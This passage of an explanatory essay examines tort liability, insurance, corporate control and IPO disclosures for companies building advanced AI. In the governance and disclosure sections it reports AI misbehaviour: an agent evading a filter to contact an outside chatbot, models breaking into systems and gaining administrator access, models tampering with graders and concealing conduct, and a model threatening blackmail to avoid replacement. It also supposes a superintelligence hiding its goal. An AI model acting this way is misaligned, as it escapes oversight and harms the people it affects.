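US law would probably not allow this award today. Victims usually have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main weaknesses of current law. He is highly confident in this description but acknowledges that his proposed changes are much more controversial.

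The most obvious weakness of punitive damages is that they also depend on the unknown probability. In the port case, they would be $10 million if the probability were 1 in 100,000, and $100 billion if it were 1 in 10. The court would at least have a real failure and the system's records to study, which is more than anyone has before an accident.

In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil takes seriously another objection, that developers might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. They could, for instance, keep an agent away from ports but leave its goals unchanged. He replies that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, and be highest for accidents that a developer could prevent only by also making a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but a court would need to understand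 the system quite well to apply it. And a superintelligence hiding an unintended goal might avoid causing small accidents until it could cause a large one.

Other scholars would give the courts a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law of compensation for harm, mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers creating risks for other people. He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil.

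### Intent and causation in opaque systems

Some laws apply only to deliberate wrongdoing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that such laws can fail when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did.

A bank might tell an AI system to trade profitably, and the system might learn to place large orders and cancel them seconds later, which moves the price in its favour. A human trader who planned this would be committing spoofing, a crime that requires an intention to cancel. Nobody at the bank would have had that intention, and nobody could find it by inspecting the system's parameters. The victims may also struggle to prove causation, because they must connect their losses to something the bank did, and courts often ask whether the losses were a foreseeable result.

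Bathaee proposed a sliding scale for proving intent and causation, based on how well people can understand the AI system and how closely they supervise it. He preferred this to strict liability for all AI, partly because he thought strict liability would hurt smaller companies. If someone at a bank could follow the system's reasoning and approved each trade, the usual tests would apply. If the bank let an opaque system trade alone, a court would require less proof, so the bank couldn't benefit from having chosen a system it didn't understand.

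The scale would put an unsupervised superintelligence at the far end, where the victims have the least to prove. If the bank employed someone to approve every trade, but that person accepted 500 in a row without understanding them, like the pension trustees in the earlier example, a court would have to decide whether that counted as supervision.

### A lawsuit before the disaster

All these remedies require somebody to suffer harm first. On November 12, 2026, four non-profit groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court, hoping to prevent harm. They want an order that bars the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one, as Athrappully reports.

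The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with public health or safety.

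The companies' own warnings are central to the complaint. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, it also alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Both points suit a claim about kinds of harm, because the groups don't have to say what any particular system will do.

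The advocacy groups have to show that the companies' conduct has already cost them money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case might succeed. An order freezing new models may be harder to get, because a judge would have to halt a large part of an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened. The judge would also need a way to decide whether a new model is "more capable", which is difficult if it is better at mathematics and worse at law.

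As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no formal response from the companies. The journalist Andrew Moran reported that the suit was still pending when Anthropic's shares began trading later that month. Florida and a group of eight other states have separate cases against OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the eight states want financial penalties and limits on self-improving models. Some of the companies accused of moving too fast also face another lawsuit, which accuses several developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

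### Pricing a risk without a history

A developer that might have to pay for a disaster will want insurance. The fair premium, before the insurer adds its costs and profit, is the probability of the loss times its size, which is the right-hand side of Hand's formula. For a $10 billion loss with an annual probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the fair premium is between $1 million and $100 million a year. An insurer that charged $1 million when the true probability was 1 in 100 would lose $99 million a year on average. If it charged $100 million when the probability was 1 in 10,000, hardly anyone would buy the policy.

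The insurer could treat the two extremes as equally likely and charge their average, $50.5 million. But if it thought the lower probability was nine times as likely as the higher one, the premium would be $10.9 million. It has no data for choosing between these weightings. After ten years without a disaster, the $50.5 million premium would fall only to about $48 million, because ten such years are likely even if the yearly probability is 1 in 100.

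In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can give a reliable probability. House fires are a measurable risk because an insurer can count how many of a million houses burned last year. Some statisticians reject the distinction because a person can always name the odds at which they would bet. Insurers do sometimes name such odds, for instance for the launch of a new type of rocket, but they also limit how much they will pay, and that limit protects them whatever the true probability is.

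Many customers may also suffer the same loss at once, as could the patients of the thousand identical AI systems compared with surgeons earlier. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover and each has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in any year, so the insurer pays $100 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, $200 million will be enough in all but one or two years in a thousand. If all the companies rely on one AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will need $10 billion.

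That makes the cover far more expensive. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, holding $200 million in reserve costs $16 million a year and holding $10 billion costs $800 million. Each company's premium would rise from about $116,000 to $900,000, even though its chance of a claim hadn't changed. In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. The danger he describes is a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

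### What insurers exclude

Aon says over 90% of insurance for AI risks is "silent", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Silent policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may already be covering AI risks that they never priced.

In late 2025, three large US insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions but wanted the option. In January 2026, the data company Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such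 as defamation. Form CG 40 48 is narrower and leaves physical harm covered.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, and few insurers had used theirs. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. This could change quickly, because businesses usually renew their cover every year and Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

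Some insurers now sell policies for AI, but their coverage limits are low. Munich Re covers up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors, so a developer would need 200 such policies to cover a $10 billion loss. Some new policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which would rule out coverage for any superintelligence whose decisions people couldn't follow. Insurers often test a system before they cover it, which gives outsiders a useful check on its developer, although a model that recognizes the test could mislead an insurer as easily as a regulator.

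Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the filing's description of the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving". Companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk in these filings, but experience lends this one some support. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far more ordinary loss.

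### The nuclear precedent

Some industry officials want the US government to cover the losses that insurers won't. It has done something similar for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Congress acted because private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what they might owe.

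Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large nuclear reactor currently buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, the total available is about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that amount, and the Act commits Congress only to consider what else to do for the victims. After a serious accident, operators can also lose the right to argue that they were careful, which brings the scheme close to strict liability.

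One advantage of the second layer for AI is that operators pay into it only after an accident, so nobody has to work out a fair premium beforehand. They also have a reason to watch each other's safety, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. Five AI developers could raise the same $16 billion if each agreed to contribute $3.2 billion, which the richest could afford.

The comparison with nuclear reactors is weaker on prediction. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, but nobody has a similar list of parts for an AI system's decisions. A reactor also stays in one place and causes a known kind of harm, whereas copies of an AI model can run in thousands of companies, including some its developer may not know about.

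Nuclear operators also accept much closer control in return for the limit on their liability. A federal agency must license every reactor before it can run and can order it to shut down. US law has no equivalent for frontier AI. If the government capped AI developers' liability without gaining similar powers, developers would face lower costs for taking risks and would still decide how much risk to take.

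The cap is also low for a real disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, at least six times what the American fund could pay. Taxpayers or the victims would have to cover the rest. If superintelligence led to the worst outcomes people fear, there might be no survivors to compensate.

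## Who controls a company that is trying to build it?

Lawsuits and most insurance deal with harm after it happens. The people best placed to prevent it are usually those running the company that built the system. Suppose an engineer reports that a model in training has been sending messages to an outside server, and nobody knows why. The company's safety policy doesn't cover this because the people who wrote it never imagined it. Somebody has to decide whether to stop a training run that costs millions of dollars a day.

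That decision falls to whoever holds residual control, the right to decide whatever the rules leave open. This right matters more at a company trying to build superintelligence than at most others, because its products are likely to do things that no existing policy covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, have given this right to different people.

### Five days at OpenAI

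In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On November 17 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the right to dismiss him, but Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman returned five days later, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

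The directors had formal authority over OpenAI, but the staff and Microsoft had much of the real power because they could leave the directors with almost no employees. Many employees also held valuable shares, which gave them a financial reason to want the crisis to end.

The episode is a poor test of how a board would handle a dangerous model, though. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. Staff might well support a board that showed them clear evidence of danger, but they would be harder to persuade if the directors had only a strange result that nobody could explain.

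### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. After the reorganization, the foundation owned about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation controls the business through a right to appoint and remove its directors, which doesn't depend on the size of the foundation's stake.

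The foundation also has a safety and security committee, which can order changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit, secured this power in negotiations with OpenAI. They also secured a rule that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must also weigh shareholders' financial interests.

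The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, when it began, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the foundation would mostly have been overruling its own directors. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Second, the power to stop a release comes late in a model's development, after internal tests like the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

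The agreement could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last amendment before it set the share price, describes five classes of stock. Only Class A and Class N give holders a financial stake in the company.

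| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most of the directors |
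| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |

The founders' Class F stock is a single share that carries about 50.1% of the total shareholder vote, even if Anthropic issues more stock. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarizes the final prospectus, each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. Any four of the seven founders can therefore settle an ordinary shareholder vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, so the public could decide a question that divided the founders.

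The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their economic stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder with about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, which carries 1.6% of the total vote. Together they own around 22% of that class and, with the Class F share included, have about 61% of the votes.

Those votes don't decide who runs the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reports, and the founders' votes are enough to choose the other three. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon.

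The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to persuade the four directors it had elected, or replace them with others who agreed, and those four could then outvote the other three. This could take longer than a decision about a misbehaving model allows. It also works only if all four seats are filled, and one was vacant in early October 2026, as the LessWrong writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board could then split three against three, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

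The trustees also need to know when to act. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. These people have run large organizations, and medicine is a reasonable place to learn about dangerous products, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them whether an odd training result was serious. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter, thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

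Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to make a safety decision that reduces profit, but it is less clear that it requires them to. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law protects directors if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would have made it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and at a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, that was about 24,100 shares.

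### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of Altman's dismissal telling worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Critics of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust worried instead that it might be too weak to do anything investors disliked. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details.

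The trust agreement was still private in October 2026, according to loops, who found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the private agreement. A paper that Fortune discussed that June preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. It identified the power of a large majority of investors to end the arrangement as a key difference.

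The founders then strengthened their position. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first draft filing had no Class F share and that a later draft added it. Mowshowitz concludes from the public filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which depend almost entirely on how much of their ordinary stock they have pledged to charity.

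Weighting votes by charitable pledges is a clever way to favour employees with less personal money at stake. But they still have a reason to want a higher share price, since it would give their chosen charities more to spend.

Anthropic's trust is therefore better protected against outside investors than against the company's founders and staff acting together. At OpenAI in 2023, employees and a dismissed chief executive defeated the board by threatening to leave, whereas a similar group at Anthropic could prevail by voting. This makes a chaotic five-day dispute like OpenAI's less likely, but the trust may be unable to stop the founders and staff if they are all making the same mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, one of the murkier parts of the structure is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their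 devotion to safety.

The founders' control has no fixed end date. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares after a further 450 days, without paying for them. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, so its influence would be greatest after most of the founders who created it had gone. That may be too late if superintelligence arrives as soon as some of them expect.

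### SpaceX and control by one person

SpaceX has no equivalent of the trust. It bought xAI in early 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. That offering concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic plans to spread it among seven people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI had been a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

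Control by one person has an advantage in an emergency. Musk could stop a training run without persuading a trust or assembling a majority. But if he wanted to continue, nobody else in the company would have the votes to replace him.

A group can correct some of its members' errors. Suppose each of seven founders has a 20% chance of making the wrong decision about whether to stop. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is about 3%. But the errors of Anthropic's founders are unlikely to be independent, because they left OpenAI together, some have known each other for more than a decade, and they would all be hearing from the same researchers. Having the group decide instead of a single founder therefore probably reduces the risk of error by much less than in this example.

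### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning meant for models it planned to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.) That pause lasted two weeks, but the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

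The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

Anthropic also paused some of its work. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests. A month later, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

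These decisions show that managers will sometimes stop voluntarily. They are weaker evidence about the foundation or the trust, because nobody needs a special right to stop the work when the chief executive already wants to stop. None of these pauses is known to have happened when the chief executive wanted to continue, which is the harder case.

The companies also gave up fairly little in these pauses compared with what a superintelligence might require. Both could keep selling their existing products. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably OpenAI's largest loss, but by late October Mowshowitz was already expecting a version 6.2. Each pause also had an obvious reason, because models had broken into computers, evaded a filter or failed a test. Developers of a smarter system with an unintended goal might see no such reason to stop until much later.

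By contrast, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking safeguards to a model's abilities, until version 3.0 took effect on February 24. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

The case for the change is that a pause by only one developer may not make anyone safer. If the most careful developer stops for six months and a less careful one takes the lead, the world might get a dangerous system at about the same time from a worse company. But every developer can make this argument, and most consider themselves the careful one. The pauses later that year also suggest that a developer can stop for a few weeks without falling too far behind to catch up.

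Anthropic was a public benefit corporation throughout, and the trust already existed. Under the policy's rules, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with the new version or objected and lost. The trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board. They became one on April 14, according to an online comment by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. A pledge that the board can remove is mostly useful as a warning, because the public can learn from its removal that the company's plans have changed.

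### Amodei's promise

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reports.

Mowshowitz had read the company's October filing differently. He thought it showed that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would act only if the whole industry did. He also took Anthropic's core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

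The two can be partly reconciled. Slowing the frontier means slowing the most advanced systems everywhere, which no company can do alone. Delaying its own model until it passes its tests is a much smaller commitment, and Anthropic could keep it while still racing. Anthropic also added new text on AI safety in an amendment on November 2, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so Mowshowitz was not reading the final wording.

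But Amodei's statement sounds stronger than that smaller commitment, and unlike the February policy, it makes no exception for a close race. If a rival were about to overtake Anthropic, it is unclear whether the company would follow the statement or the policy. Anthropic also decides for itself when it is confident enough. The promise is therefore better evidence of what Amodei intends than of what the company would have to do.

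Money could make the promise difficult to keep. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale raised roughly another $79 billion. Together, these come to about three times the first year's payments, before wages and other costs, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford. If the remaining commitments fell evenly over the following nine years, they would come to around $92 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $17 billion, so it needs to grow a great deal to pay for the computers it has ordered.

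### Outsiders inside the company

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

All these boards have the right to stop a model, but they learn about it mostly from the people who want to build it. Embedded evaluators could help with this problem. METR used its access to OpenAI to correct the first guess at why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an evaluator already working inside the company might have noticed the warning signs before the attack.

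Evaluators' findings can't stop a model on their own. An evaluator who reports only to the chief executive adds little if the chief executive ignores the warnings. Evaluation would be a much stronger check if evaluators could report directly to Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee and publish their findings without the company's permission. They would also need protection from dismissal, since a company could otherwise replace them with friendlier evaluators. Even then, they would face the same limits as any other human reviewer when evaluating a superintelligence.

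### Should shareholders be able to interfere?

The best argument for insulating a company from its shareholders is that they bear only part of the harm it might do. Suppose a pause would cost the company $2 billion in profit and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, of which the company would have to pay only $500 million. Directors who cared only about shareholders would carry on, because pausing would give up $2 billion to save $500 million. They would pause if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A pension fund whose members would suffer some of that harm might prefer the pause too, but no investor can be sure that the others will vote for it.

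Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports another warning that the structure could make an unwelcome takeover harder. Some people would see that as a benefit, because a hostile buyer could otherwise acquire a very powerful system along with the company.

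The same insulation protects a bad decision. If the founders became convinced that a dangerous model was safe, public shareholders couldn't vote them down or replace a majority of the board. Large holders could still sue over the public benefit duty, and anyone could sell, so the Los Angeles Times column goes a little too far when it says shareholders could do "nothing". Selling matters more at a company that will probably have to raise money again. But it puts pressure on the founders only by lowering the share price, which could also fall if they did the right thing and paused.

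Shareholders can also push for more caution. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls a majority of its votes, so the activists could not win without him, which made it easier for the company to ignore them.

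## What can investors know, and what are they pricing?

Investors who can't outvote a founder can still decide whether to buy shares and what to pay for them. To decide well, they need to know something about the company's prospects and risks. This is why a US company must publish a prospectus when it holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The prospectus must include a "risk factors" section that describes what could harm the investment.

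### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that this section has 69,800 words, more than four times as many as the one in Meta's IPO filing.

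Many of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 concern ordinary matters such as competition, regulation and keeping good staff. But Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. This should not have surprised investors, because Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz complains in thezvi that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an everyday business problem.

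The passages about testing are more informative. Anthropic admits that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. AI models, including Anthropic's, have also tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them, which could make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because models are getting better at concealing what they do, Nolan reports. This is an unusual warning to give buyers, since most manufacturers understand a product better as they gain experience with it.

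Anthropic expects similar problems with new abilities. Its models already write much of its code and do some of its safety research. CBS News reports a warning that these models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Their abilities may also improve faster than Anthropic can develop and check safeguards for them.

Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic's warnings about blackmail and self-preservation apply to existing models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* treats them as applying only to future systems, but Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledged behaviour resembling blackmail in existing models, including its own. Mills is probably right, because in 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

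A company that warns investors about a risk without revealing that it has already happened can face a shareholder lawsuit. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible security failures without revealing that it had already found one in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to describe the real break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed that four models were involved, that the sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and that one model had obtained an administrator's access and changed settings.

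An earlier draft of the prospectus, which leaked in September, already contained the existential warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported that 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risk. The draft mentioned plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, well short of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic had committed by November. The two totals may not cover exactly the same contracts, but an investor could use either in a financial model, which nobody can do with the warning about humanity.

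### Do longer warnings mean greater danger?

The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's business is. SpaceX, which launches people on rockets, used 38 of more than 250 pages in its prospectus for risk factors, Boston 25 News reports. That is about 15% of the document, compared with 28% for Anthropic. In Mills's comparison of technology IPOs, the second-longest risk section after Anthropic's belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, at 50,400 words, though few people consider quantum computers a threat to humanity.

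A company has good reason to warn too much. Buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important danger, but they would struggle to show that an extra warning had cost them anything. A general warning is therefore weak evidence of how worried a company is, while a specific and embarrassing admission, such as the one about measuring alignment, is stronger evidence. The SEC doesn't vouch for the prospectus either, and Anthropic had to state on the cover that no regulator had judged its "accuracy or adequacy".

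Investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI before its 2025 reorganization, even though the company had advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In this scenario, OpenAI has achieved its goal and the investors are alive, but their shares may be of little use to them.

Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, who lead the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, think company filings should cover commercial risks rather than runaway superintelligence. They worry more about the harm companies could do in trying to make money from AI, as social networks did by competing for people's attention. On this view, a regulator should ask for figures that outsiders can compare from year to year, showing how a company runs its products and earns money from them.

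An investor choosing between two AI developers learns little from a warning that either might end civilization. It is much more useful to know that one gets nearly a quarter of its revenue from two customers, as Anthropic did in 2025, according to the leaked draft. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road made a similar point to the Los Angeles Times, saying the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow.

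Noren's remark also suggests why safety and commercial risks are hard to separate. A model that ignores its instructions is a safety problem, and it becomes a commercial one when the company can't sell it, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. A rule that left runaway systems out of filings might also leave out early signs of them. It would make more sense to require commercial figures and facts about incidents and tests, and to give less space to general statements about humanity's future.

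### Four futures and one price

Even with perfect disclosure, investors would have to put a value on outcomes that have never happened. Suppose they think an AI company has four possible futures. The figures here are invented, and the values are in today's money.

| Outcome | Probability | Value to shareholders | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 60% | $1 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
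| Great success | 25% | $6 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Success whose profits the owners can't keep | 10% | Zero | Zero |
| Catastrophe | 5% | Zero | Zero |
| Total | 100% | | $2.1 trillion |

The company is worth $2.1 trillion, and more than two thirds of that comes from an outcome with a 25% chance. The third outcome is broadly the one OpenAI warned about. A company could build a superintelligence, but then its government could take over the company, or rivals with equally good systems could push prices down to cost. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the risks in Anthropic's filing.

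If investors move ten percentage points of probability from great success to success without profits, the value falls to $1.5 trillion. The technology works equally well in both outcomes, which differ only in who benefits. Moving the same ten points from great success to catastrophe also gives $1.5 trillion. Someone who saw the price fall by $600 billion couldn't tell whether investors had become more worried about a tax or about a catastrophe.

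A rising price can be just as misleading. Suppose investors now expect a faster race and put the chances at 50% for ordinary growth, 30% for great success, 5% for success without profits and 15% for catastrophe. The value rises from $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion, even though the chance of catastrophe has tripled.

Investors also can't work backwards from the price to the probabilities. An investor who gives the two worthless outcomes a combined chance of 25% could arrive at a value of $1.5 trillion. So could one who gives ordinary growth 90%, great success 10% and the worthless outcomes no chance. At a JPMorgan event before the listing, Amodei said the best advice he'd had was to "never let your company be worth a single dollar more than it's really worth". That would be hard to follow even for a shareholder who agreed with every value in the table, because the company's worth also depends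 on the probabilities.

### Why can't a price reveal the chance of extinction?

Share prices are useful partly because people with better information can profit by correcting them, which is why an ordinary investor can't easily predict where they will go next. This correction doesn't work for the risk of human extinction. Suppose a trader is sure that investors have underestimated that risk. If she sells her shares now and is right, her portfolio will have done better by the time she dies, but she won't be able to use the gain. No other asset would help, because none pays its holder after extinction. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's securities, writing that if AI kills everyone, the company's stock and bonds "perform identically".

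Investors could profit from predicting a catastrophe that people survive. For example, an investor who expects an AI system to black out a country could buy shares in companies that make generators. Markets might therefore be quite informative about this kind of disaster, though only about losses to publicly traded companies.

A trader who fears extinction can still benefit from saving less and spending more now. If many people did this, it would affect interest rates.

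### Interest rates, growth and death

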